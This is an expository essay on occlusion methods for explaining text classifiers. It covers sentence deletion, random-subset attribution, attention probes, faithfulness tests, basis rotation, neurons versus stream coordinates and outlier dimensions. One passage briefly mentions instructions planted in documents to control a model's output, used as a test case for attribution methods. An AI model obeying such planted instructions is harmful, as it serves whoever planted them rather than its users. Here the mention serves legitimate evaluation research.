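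Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much dependence single deletions can hide. They gave four models questions about long documents, with six pages as input, and covered the place where annotators had located the answer. When another place on those pages stated the same fact, 76–94% of the correct answers survived. When they covered every copy, 20–53% survived. So for 41–56% of the correct answers, deleting one location made it seem irrelevant, even though the answer depended on the fact stated there. Covering random lines of equal area changed far fewer answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues had selected inputs that contained a copy. Copies are common, though. In one of their samples, 19.5% of questions had an exact restatement outside the annotated location, and financial reports had many more.

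To fix this, Yuan and colleagues delete all the copies together. They had a model find the copies, which recovered 78% of the difference between covering one location and covering them all. For a text classifier, an analyst can group sentences that make the same point and do one extra run per group, with the whole group deleted. Testing every pair of sentences is also possible, but 36 sentences make 630 pairs.

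A low score can also have a cause outside the text. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports using deletion to try to tell whether a language model's claims came from the supplied passages or from its training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, deleting one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and deleting all the passages scored only 0.619 to 0.751. Repetition between passages can't explain the second result, so the models must often have produced the same claim from memory. A classifier's default class can have a similar but simpler effect. If the hotel classifier predicts "would recommend" for an empty text, the part of the logit behind that prediction need not show up in any sentence's deletion score.

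### Random subsets

Several methods deal with joint effects by deleting many sentences at once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each with probability one half, and run the model on each subset. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of sentences present:

$$\hat{g}(v) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j v_j,$$

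where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $\beta_j$ is the sentence's score. They fit log-odds instead of probabilities, since a straight line can leave the range from 0 to 1, and they use a fitting method (the lasso) that sets most weights to zero. The lasso suits this problem because usually only a few sentences affect a given output. In one example they used 32 runs to score 98 sentences, when leave-one-out would have needed 99. Random subsets can therefore be cheaper than leave-one-out on a long text, although they cost more on a short one.

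LIME is an older method that works in much the same way but gives more weight to subsets close to the full text. A sentence's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the output when that sentence is added, taken over every order in which the sentences could be added. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text. The exact calculation takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ sentences, which is 8 for the hotel review and about 69 billion for 36 sentences, so in practice Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

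For the hotel review, suppose that the room sentence alone gets a logit of 1.7 and the empty text gets 0.3. With the logits already given, that completes the eight runs:

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The room was clean. | +0.9 | +1.18 |
| The staff were friendly and quick. | +1.4 | +1.78 |
| The rate was far too high. | −1.5 | −1.17 |

The complaint has the largest leave-one-out score by absolute size and the smallest Shapley value. It lowers the logit by 1.5 when both sentences of praise are present but by only 0.9 when it stands alone, and the Shapley value averages over these cases. The sentences of praise have larger Shapley values than leave-one-out scores because each matters more when the other is missing. An analyst who wants to know what would have happened without the complaint should report −1.5. The Shapley value instead divides the total among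 the sentences.

Occluding random subsets of sentences reveals repeated evidence but splits the credit among the copies. If $k$ sentences each suffice to raise the output by $D$, each has a Shapley value of $D/k$. With ContextCite's sampling, a copy changes the output only when all the others are missing, so its expected weight is $D/2^{k-1}$ even before the lasso shrinks it. Yuan and colleagues found that when a fact had copies, its annotated location got about a third of the usual ContextCite score and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Together, the copies got about as much as a single location normally would. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* instead proposes giving credit only for what a model couldn't recover from the rest of the text. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one produced the ranking.

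These methods have other drawbacks. A text with half its sentences missing is further from the classifier's training data than a text with one missing, so the off-distribution objection is stronger. The analyst also has to fit a new formula for every text (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025). Sampling makes the scores vary from run to run. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) computed Kernel SHAP scores ten times for the same texts, with more than 2,000 subsets each time. When they dropped whole sentences, the top quarter of the ranking was more stable than that of a word ranking in all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. When they added up word scores to get sentence scores, the sentence scores were often less stable than the word scores.

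Running the classifier on each sentence alone supplements leave-one-out with less computation, for a total of $2n + 1$ runs. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score each sentence by adding the drop in output when it is deleted to the change in output when it stands alone. In 94% of their test cases, the top-scoring sentence was one that all five annotators had marked, against 81% for leave-one-out and ContextCite. The test used only eight records of AI agents at work, so the difference is a handful of cases. Reporting the drop and the change separately is also better, because their sum can't distinguish a necessary sentence from a sufficient one.

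### Leave-one-out against human-marked evidence

Cheng and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison of these methods on classifiers. They studied classifiers built from language models, which they call System One models. Each one takes a document, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer in one run, without writing any text. Some were ordinary language models that could only choose among the listed answers, and others had been trained further as classifiers.

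The test had 3,279 questions from seven datasets, covering reading passages, scientific abstracts, contracts, comparisons of two entities, financial reports, clinical trials and government guidance. Annotators had marked the evidence for the correct answer in each document. The median document had 36 units, and an average question had 2.4 marked ones. Cheng and colleagues ranked the units with each method and counted how often the top unit was a marked one. Here are the results for a classifier called Jeff-1.1-Large and for Gemma-4-31B-it, the language model from which it was built:

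| Method | Extra runs per question | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | one per unit | 78.4% | 62.9% |
| ContextCite | 128 | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| LIME | 32 | 78.9% | 66.2% |
| Kernel SHAP | 33 | 62.6% | 54.4% |
| Jevidence | none | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap with the question | none | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Random order | none | 9.9% | 9.9% |

ContextCite beat leave-one-out on all eight models for which Cheng and colleagues report both. Kernel SHAP did worse than leave-one-out on all eight, but it used only 32 sampled subsets for 36 units, and the software gave a nonzero score to at most ten units per document. This result is therefore a poor guide to how well Shapley values would do if computed from more subsets.

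Jevidence is Cheng and colleagues' own method. It uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much information each position in a transformer takes from each other position. For every unit of the document, they record how much attention it receives from the last position of the prompt and, on average, from several positions just before that one. A linear probe combines these numbers into a score by taking a weighted sum, with 640 weights for Jeff-1.1-Large. They trained the probe on 44,747 other questions to predict leave-one-out scores, so it needed no human-marked evidence. Once the probe is trained, Jevidence adds 2–7% to the time of a single run, while leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as a run with Jevidence.

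On 20 of 24 models, the probe's top unit was a marked one more often than leave-one-out's. The four exceptions were all ordinary language models from the Qwen3 family. ContextCite also beat the probe on two of the eight models where Cheng and colleagues tested both, so the ordering in the table doesn't hold for every model. Most of the probe's gain over an earlier attention method came from choosing the right positions. Training on single deletions instead of random ones raised the average from 56.0% to 63.1%, and then taking attention from the positions before the last raised it to 83.5%. Switching the training scores from log-odds to probability made no difference.

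It is odd that a probe trained only on leave-one-out scores should beat leave-one-out. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues made two further runs for each question, one without any of the marked units and one with nothing else, and sorted the questions into four groups:

- **One marked unit matters.** Deleting a single marked unit lowers the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
- **Only the set matters.** No single deletion does this, but deleting all the marked units does.
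- **Other units carry the evidence too.** Deleting all the marked units has little effect, yet they are enough to preserve the answer on their own, and the answer changes without the document.
- **The document isn't needed.** This group contains the remaining questions, most of which the model can answer without the document.

On questions where one marked unit mattered, the probe beat leave-one-out by only 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B-it. In the other three groups, it led by 20–30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 34–42 on Gemma-4-31B-it. This is likely because the probe learned what attention to evidence looks like from questions where deletion works, and the same pattern is present in questions where deletion shows nothing.

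Because probabilities saturate, the 0.05 threshold may exclude from the first group some questions that contain a unit with a large effect on the logit. This does not affect the leave-one-out ranking. The human marks are also imperfect. When unmarked units carry the same evidence as marked ones, leave-one-out may rank an unmarked unit first and be counted as wrong.

### What influenced the model and what justifies the answer

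Leave-one-out may not have failed on questions that the model can answer without the document. If no sentence affected the decision, low scores for every sentence are correct. They look wrong only when compared with annotations that mark where a person would find support for the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the two things contributive and corroborative attribution. A contributive source caused the output, while a corroborative source supports it. When a model misinterprets a sentence and gives a wrong answer, the sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. The difference is even greater when someone plants an instruction in a document to control the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked such instructions first more than 95% of the time. A method designed to find supporting sources should ignore them.

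Cheng and colleagues say they want to find evidence for the answer, not explain the model's decision. This distinction matters in one of their experiments, where they took 550 questions about financial reports and asked whether a proposed answer was right. The proposed answer was the correct number, a wrong number or just the letter x, and the marked evidence was the same in all three versions. The probe's accuracy hardly changed, but leave-one-out's fell with the wrong number and the letter, in the worst cases by 60% or more. A model can presumably reject "x" as a financial figure without using any row of the table, so we shouldn't expect deleting the right row to change its decision. Leave-one-out did badly there at finding the evidence that justifies the answer, but it may have been right about what influenced the model.

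The same point limits the use of Jevidence as an explanation. The probe can find evidence for the correct answer when the classifier has given a wrong one, which Cheng and colleagues present as a strength. It is a strength for someone checking the answer, but a sentence that supports the correct answer can't explain why the classifier chose another. An analyst investigating that error should delete sentences and see which deletions change the decision.

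Human-marked evidence is a doubtful standard for judging an occlusion analysis. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with such evidence from which Cheng and colleagues drew some of their questions, treats agreement with people and faithfulness to the model as separate properties. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that a selection can resemble the human one without doing well on tests of faithfulness.

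### Checking a ranking

Two tests of faithfulness use only the classifier. The removal test deletes the $k$ highest-ranked sentences together, and the retention test deletes everything else:

$$\text{removal}_k = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k),$$

$$\text{retention}_k = f(x) - f(\text{the top } k \text{ alone}).$$

A good ranking has a large removal value and a small or negative retention value. The ERASER benchmark calls these values comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also treats higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency as better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so published numbers can't be safely compared without checking which definition they use.

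Neither value means much without a comparison, because deleting any two sentences may change the output. The analyst should therefore repeat both tests with randomly chosen sentences, matched in number and roughly in length. For the hotel review with $k = 2$, the top sentences are the two that praise the hotel, and deleting them lowers the logit by 2.7. The average drop over all three possible pairs is 0.93. Keeping only the praise removes the complaint and raises the logit to 3.6, so the retention value is −1.5.

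For leave-one-out, the removal test with $k = 1$ is circular. The method selects the sentence whose deletion lowers the output most, so no other method can beat it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out an "oracle" for that test. The test provides new information with larger $k$, because leave-one-out never measures the effect of deleting several sentences together. The retention test is even more independent of leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also check whether the sum of the scores in a random subset predicts the model's output on that subset. ContextCite does well on this check, but it learned its scores from the same kind of subset.

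A deeper circularity affects every value of $k$. If the classifier reacts to a side effect of deletion, such as the shorter length, that reaction will raise both the scores and the test results. Using a different occlusion method in the test, such as replacing sentences with mask tokens when the scores came from deletion, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Other checks of a ranking don't require more occlusion. One is to plant a sentence with a known effect, as in the experiments with planted instructions, and see whether it ranks first. Another is to change the classifier. Zafar and colleagues trained the same classifier twice from different random starting weights and compared the top quarter of the sentences in film reviews, ranked by Kernel SHAP. The two sets were identical in 53% of the reviews. When they compared a trained classifier with one whose upper layers had random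 weights, the sets shared no sentences in 49% of the reviews. A ranking should depend on what the classifier has learned, so this is the right pattern. However, the evidence is limited because the top quarter of a short review may be only one or two sentences, which makes complete agreement and complete disagreement both fairly likely by chance. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the two trained classifiers' word rankings matched more closely than their sentence rankings.

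### What a sentence score leaves open

A ranking that passes all these tests still shows only which sentences influenced the classifier. The score of −1.5 for "The rate was far too high" doesn't show which property of the sentence mattered. The classifier may respond to complaints about price, to the words "too high" in any context, or to whatever comes last in a review. Rewriting the sentence and running the classifier once on each version can separate these possibilities. "The ceiling was far too high" keeps the wording but isn't about price, "We paid twice what it was worth" complains about price in different words, and moving the original sentence to the front of the review tests the effect of position.

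Even then the analyst knows only which texts go with which outputs. Two classifiers could both give the complaint a score of −1.5, one through a few hidden dimensions that respond to price and the other through hundreds that respond to any negative wording. The analyst might not be able to distinguish them however many sentences in this review they delete or rewrite, although the classifiers might behave quite differently on the next review.

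## Occluding hidden dimensions

Occluding hidden dimensions can distinguish two classifiers whose sentence scores are identical. If one classifier relies on a few dimensions and the other relies on hundreds, replacing those few changes the first classifier's logit a lot and the second's very little.

### From one coordinate to a group

The analyst first chooses a vector, which can be the pooled vector, the residual stream after some layer, or the MLP neurons inside some layer. The pooled vector occurs once per text, but the other two occur at every text position, so the analyst also has to choose positions. Replacing a neuron at one position tests whether the classifier uses it there, while replacing it at all 20 positions of the hotel review tests whether the classifier uses it anywhere in the text. The analyst then runs the network on the full review up to the chosen layer, overwrites one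 number with the replacement value, runs the remaining layers, and subtracts the new logit from the original 2.1. The analyst restores that number before replacing the next one.

Scoring every neuron can take a lot of computation. Twelve layers of 3,072 neurons make 36,864 neurons, or 737,280 scores if each of the 20 positions counts separately, compared with three scores for the sentences. A common shortcut is to estimate all the scores at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes. Arora and colleagues rank neurons with a refined version of this method that needs a single backward pass through the network, then test the selected set by replacing activations in the unmodified model. The test is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and setting an activation to zero may be a large one.

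Occluding coordinates of the pooled vector takes no extra runs if the head is linear, since each score is $w_i(h_i - v)$. The score for a group is then exactly the sum of its members' scores, so zeroing coordinates 212 and 305 together lowers the review's logit by 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. This also makes it easy to find the smallest group that flips the decision, which is hard to do for words, by sorting the scores from largest to smallest and adding them until the total passes 2.1. If the nine largest scores add up to 2.0 and the tenth brings the total to 2.2, the smallest such group has ten coordinates.

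In layers further from the output, the scores of individual neurons may not sum to the group's score because, like sentences, neurons can depend on or duplicate one another. Measuring their joint effect requires occluding them together. Later layers can also compensate for an occluded neuron, so the further a layer is from the output, the weaker a small score is as evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

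As with groups of sentences, a group's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of random groups of the same size, drawn from the same layer and positions. For the pooled vector with zero as the replacement value, all 768 scores add up to $z - b$, so a random group of $k$ coordinates scores $(k/768)(z - b)$ on average. With a constant $b$ of 0.2, fifty random coordinates of the hotel review would average about 0.12. Random groups vary around this average, so the analyst should draw a few hundred and report how many score at least as high as the chosen group.

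Under a linear head, occluding the fifty coordinates with the highest scores on this review has the largest effect of any fifty by construction, so comparing them with random groups shows nothing. The control is informative when the group was chosen another way, for example from scores on other reviews, a list of high-variance coordinates, or neuron descriptions that mention price. If the chosen coordinates have unusually large values, some of the random groups should too. Otherwise the comparison may only show that bigger changes have bigger effects.

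### The same classifier in another basis

Residual-stream coordinates have a more basic problem, which two dimensions are enough to show. Take a pooled vector $h = (3, 2)$, head weights $w = (1, -1)$ and no constant. The logit is

$$z = 1 \times 3 + (-1) \times 2 = 1.$$

Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves a logit of −2, so its score is 3. Setting the second to zero leaves a logit of 3, so its score is −2. An analyst would report that the first coordinate strongly supports the class and that the second opposes it.

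Now rotate both the vector and the weights clockwise by 45 degrees, which turns any pair $(x, y)$ into $\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \frac{y-x}{\sqrt2}\right)$:

$$h' = \left(\tfrac{5}{\sqrt2},\, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad w' = \left(0,\, -\sqrt2\right).$$

The logit is still $0 + (-\sqrt2)(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}) = 1$. But the scores are now 0 for the first coordinate, whose weight is zero, and 1 for the second, so neither coordinate counts against the class any more.

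No test on texts could detect the change. A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, so for every vector $h$,

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w^\top R^\top R\, h = w \cdot h.$$

This holds for any text, including the full review and the review without its last sentence, so every prediction and every sentence score stays the same. The dimension scores change from $w_i h_i$ to $(Rw)_i (Rh)_i$, and only their sum stays the same. Replacing coordinates with their means doesn't help, since the same argument applies to $h$ minus its mean.

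The scores depend heavily on the rotation. At about 39 degrees instead of 45, both coordinates score 0.5. With 768 coordinates, one rotation aligns an axis with the head's weights and gives that coordinate all of $z - b$, while another gives all 768 coordinates equal shares. So a statement like "the decision depends on only a few stream coordinates" is incomplete without the basis.

Real transformers allow the same move throughout the network, as Elhage and colleagues point out. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this for networks that normalize each vector by dividing it by its length. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. Many models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and rescales each of them, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move these steps into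 the neighbouring weights. They wanted to shrink models rather than explain them. Rotating first let them cut directions that carry little activity, which removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter LLAMA-2 while keeping 99% of its performance on the tasks they tested.

*QuaRot* (2024), which uses the same invariance, assumes that normalization comes before each block. The original BERT normalizes after each addition and multiplies every stream coordinate by its own learned scale, and the skip connection carries the scaled values onward. Rotating BERT's whole stream would require extra matrices along the skip connection, so its stream coordinates are slightly less arbitrary than GPT-2's, but this is far from enough to give each coordinate a meaning.

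### Why a neuron is a better unit

An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the computation is tied to those particular neurons. ReLU, the simplest such function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If two neurons have inputs of 3 and −2, their activations are 3 and 0. If the inputs were first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, they would be about 0.71 and −3.54. ReLU would turn the second into zero, and rotating back would give 0.5 and 0.5. The later layers would then receive different numbers, which would change the function the classifier computes.

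Some freedom remains in how the neurons are numbered and scaled, but it doesn't affect their occlusion scores. Renumbering the neurons changes only their labels. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doubles its activation without changing what it adds to the stream. Its occlusion score stays the same whether the activation is replaced with zero or with its mean, which also doubles. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change neuron scores either. In the proof by Ashkboos and colleagues, each block's input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity, so every neuron has the same activation as before.

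The same reasoning can apply to a pooled vector. BERT's standard classifier applies a nonlinear function, tanh, to each pooled coordinate before the head, so there is some reason to treat those coordinates as natural units, though less than for neurons. A GPT-2 classifier usually normalizes the last token's stream vector and feeds it into the head without such a function, so its coordinates lack this justification.

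One experiment suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a language model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They tried both neuron activations and the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which is the same information after one more linear step. The sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity is the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

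A second kind of evidence comes from transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate an MLP block using many units, few of them active at once. These units can use any directions, but Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many end up as copies of single neurons. Across 13 transcoders, such copies made up roughly half of all unit activations in late layers. They were also the units that recurred when training started from a different random seed. The copies were rare in early layers, so the case for neurons is weaker there.

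Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives an argument for treating the residual stream and the neurons differently. A network can store more features than it has coordinates by using directions that are almost at right angles, but the features then interfere with each other somewhat. Linsefors expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, and not in the neurons, where the noise would do too much harm. The argument is supported by work on toy models, not by measurements of a classifier. If it is right, replacing one stream coordinate slightly disturbs a great many features, and the score adds up all of those disturbances.

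So "neuron 1,204 has a score of +0.3" describes the network's computation in a way that the same statement about a stream coordinate doesn't, though this doesn't mean that the neuron corresponds to a concept.

### High-variance dimensions

A few dimensions of the stream vary far more than the rest, so an analyst might start with them. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested how well a single one can separate two classes. They fine-tuned eight small language models on five two-class tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and whether one sentence paraphrases another. They called a dimension an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. In each classifier they took the dimension with the highest variance, ignored the others, and searched for the threshold on its value that best separated the classes in the training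 data.

For GPT-2, this crude rule was nearly as accurate as the full classifier. It scored 91.69% on film reviews, against 91.77% for the full classifier, and across the five tasks it lost an average of 2.85% of the full classifier's accuracy. For BERT, the average loss was 16.33%. These averages include tasks on which the full classifier was not far above chance, so the rule had little accuracy to lose. On one of the five, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the full GPT-2 classifier reached only 61.64%, while random guessing would get about 50%.

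BERT's poor result also depends on the choice of dimension. When Rudman and colleagues tried every dimension in turn, using only BERT's fifth-largest outlier lost just 0.56% on a question-answer matching task, compared with more than 22% for the largest. High variance was therefore a useful hint, but the most variable dimension wasn't always the most informative.

A threshold on one dimension is a fairly lenient test of sufficiency, because it replaces the classifier's head with a new one fitted to that dimension. It shows that the dimension contains enough information for the task, but not that the original head uses that information. Suppose two coordinates both equal +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the head gives them weights of 0 and 1. A threshold on the first coordinate classifies every review correctly, even though that coordinate's dimension score is zero on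 every review. With weights of 1 and 1, removing either coordinate halves the logit and changes no decision. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the value of one outlier dimension drives the model's decisions, but establishing this would take a removal experiment. They cite earlier work in which removing outlier dimensions badly hurt performance, as well as a paper that found these dimensions contribute little to the model's decisions.

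A two-class linear head is a threshold on a single number, $w \cdot p$, so one direction always reproduces the classifier perfectly. The GPT-2 result is surprising because a stored coordinate lies so close to a direction that works, which depends on the basis that training happened to produce. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows how easily a rotation can remove this alignment. It models a hidden vector as one outlier of size $\alpha$ plus ordinary noise in $D$ coordinates, and finds a rotation that spreads the outlier so that each coordinate gets only $\alpha/\sqrt{D}$. In a vector of 768 numbers, an outlier of 100 becomes about 3.6 in each coordinate. *QuaRot* applies such rotations to working language models to remove outliers, which make it hard to store the numbers at low precision.

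In any basis, the size of a dimension's activations is a poor guide to its importance. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, compared two ways of choosing which residual stream directions to delete. One uses only the amount of activity along a direction, and the other also uses the output's sensitivity to that direction. When they removed 30% of the directions from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, a standard measure of change in the predictions was 1.58 with the first method and 0.94 with the second. An analyst who wants to know which dimensions matter therefore has to measure their effect on the output rather than rely on an activation plot.

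### Masking a range of values

Removing a dimension affects everything the classifier uses it for, including uses the analyst wasn't asking about. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in text classifiers in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the hidden state after a layer, not a unit inside the MLP block, so their results concern the arbitrary kind of coordinate.

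For each class in a dataset, Haider and colleagues picked the 30% of coordinates with the highest activation. In a GPT-2 classifier of film reviews, the sets for "positive" and "negative" shared more than 60% of their members. Two random sets of that size would share about 30%, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and they interpret this as a sign that single coordinates encode several concepts. The overlap could also have simpler causes. A coordinate that is large in every text, like coordinate 305 of the hotel review, will be in both sets without encoding either class. And a coordinate that is high for praise and slightly lower for complaints can be in both sets while encoding only one concept.

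They then set the selected coordinates to zero and measured the damage, both to the class they were targeting and to the other classes. They compared this with a gentler intervention. For each coordinate they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its values on texts of the target class, and replaced the value with zero only if it fell between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. Here are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. AG-News sorts news stories into four classes and DBPedia-14 sorts encyclopedia entries into fourteen:

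| Model and dataset | Whole coordinate: target class | Whole coordinate: other classes | Range only: target class | Range only: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |

Masking a range does about as much damage to the target class and usually less to the others. For GPT-2 on AG-News, however, the average probability of the correct answer in the other classes fell further with range masking (22 points against 16), although accuracy fell less. In the Llama model, which did the task from a few examples without fine-tuning, both methods severely damaged performance on the other classes. The masked groups were also very large, at half of all coordinates for GPT-2 and BERT and 30% for Llama,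 and a random-group control is most useful for groups of this size.

The width of the range explains both parts of the result. If the values follow a bell curve, a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers nearly 99% of the target class, so masking it affects that class almost as much as removing the coordinate would. The effect on another class depends on the distance between the two classes' means. If the spreads are equal and the means are four standard deviations apart, only about 7% of the other class's values fall inside the range. If the means are two standard deviations apart, 69% do, and range masking then harms that class only somewhat less than removing the coordinate.

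I'd be cautious about the further claim that each concept has its own range within a coordinate.

Whether the rule masks a coordinate depends on the coordinate's value, which already carries information about the class. When the rule is applied to hundreds of coordinates, a text of the target class loses nearly all of them, while other texts lose fewer. The damage would therefore be selective even if the later computation used every coordinate the same way across its whole range.

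Other evidence suggests that the effect of a direction can change with its size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produce one behaviour and together produce an unrelated third. Because Hewitt used training to search for these vectors, they show that such effects can occur but not how often they do. As a simple precaution, an occlusion analysis below a linear head can use ten replacement values across the coordinate's normal range, rather than one, and plot the output. One score can summarize a roughly straight line, but if the line bends or turns back, the score holds only for the replacement value that produced it.

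### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

For years most researchers thought single neurons were too hard to interpret to be worth studying, because many respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. In 2026 several groups challenged this view, and at least one other group disputed their challenge. The groups measured different things, and their results conflict less than their papers' titles suggest.

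Occlusion can measure how many neurons a model needs. On the verb task, Arora and colleagues replaced everything outside a chosen set of neurons with its average activity, and about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Tigges and colleagues tested text in general, using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

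*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied by holding the rise in error at 2.9% and counting the neurons that 23 open models had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also found that the 7.8% kept in the earlier test leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

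The figures of a few hundred and 286,000 are compatible, because choosing between "is" and "are" in simple sentences uses a much smaller part of a model than predicting any text. A hotel-review classifier presumably falls somewhere in between, since it makes one narrow decision but has to make it for every kind of text that guests write.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that a neuron usually does one job. In the models at issue, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of one model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can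 be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The reply by inneratom-ai doesn't test this estimate, though a study of it is planned.

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons by giving them to a judge model. With only a neuron's description, the judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. They also found that neurons exert most of their influence at extreme activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their values. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder unit's, but examples from across its whole range were clearly harder. In occlusion, a neuron that a review activates only moderately can therefore have a sizeable score on that review even though its description,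 which comes from the strongest cases, fits badly.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. They found that few neurons add two unrelated concepts at once, which supports those who are optimistic about reading individual neurons. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons relate to the fact. An analyst who replaces one neuron at a time should therefore expect many small scores, even in a network whose neurons are individually readable.

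Two of these projects come close to text classification. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units whose activity separates the classes in a collection of 113 two-class tasks, and neurons did at least as well as transcoder units in all eight comparisons. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Both results concern the information in a neuron's activity. Like the threshold experiment on GPT-2, they don't test whether removing a neuron changes a classifier's decision.

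Shabalin and Piotrowski also give a good reason not to name a neuron after the task it does well on. They searched for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases and got an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each selected neuron most almost never contained the phrase, while for transcoder units it did in 75.6% of cases. So a neuron can separate two classes of hotel review almost perfectly and still respond mainly to something else.

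All these measurements come from language models, mostly recent ones whose MLP blocks multiply two signals. BERT and GPT-2, which still underlie many classifiers, have an older design without that multiplication. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so a classifier built from a recent language model may inherit that model's readable neurons. However, the models they fine-tuned still generated text. Anyone who wants to rely on neuron descriptions in a hotel classifier should first test a sample of them by predicting from each description which held-out reviews will activate the neuron.

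### Use without a meaning or a source

A nonzero dimension score shows that the later computation uses the coordinate, in the sense that replacing its actual value changes the output. The +0.4 for coordinate 212 of the pooled vector depends only on the coordinate's value, its weight and the replacement, so the score would be the same whether the coordinate tracked friendly staff, short reviews or the word "quick".

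The calculation also omits the text that produced the value. Occluding more coordinates can't recover that text, because every run starts from the same hidden vector.

Even choosing a coordinate at a particular text position doesn't identify the source of its information, which may come from elsewhere in the text. A neuron that matters at the word "rate" in the eighth layer may be responding to the staff sentence, because the eight attention blocks before it, including the eighth layer's own, can carry information from that sentence to "rate".

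## Choosing the layer

An analyst who occludes a hidden dimension also has to choose a layer. Coordinate 212 of the residual stream exists after each of the example classifier's twelve layers, and its score can differ between layers. Sentence occlusion doesn't require this choice, because every layer runs again on the shorter text.

### One coordinate at three depths

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a coordinate's value after layer 9 is its value after layer 3 plus whatever layers 4 to 9 added:

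$$h_i^{(9)} = h_i^{(3)} + \sum_{l=4}^{9} u_i^{(l)}.$$

Setting the coordinate to zero after layer 3 removes only what had accumulated by then. Layers 4 to 9 still add their updates, which may differ from the original ones because the layers' input has changed. Setting it to zero after layer 9 removes everything accumulated through that layer, and only three layers remain to process the change.

In early layers, a vector still mostly represents the word at its own position. The vector at "rate" after layer 1 probably holds more about that word than about the staff, so its scores are fairly easy to connect with a place in the text. Explaining how a replacement in that vector changed the logit is much harder, because eleven more layers of computation come between them.

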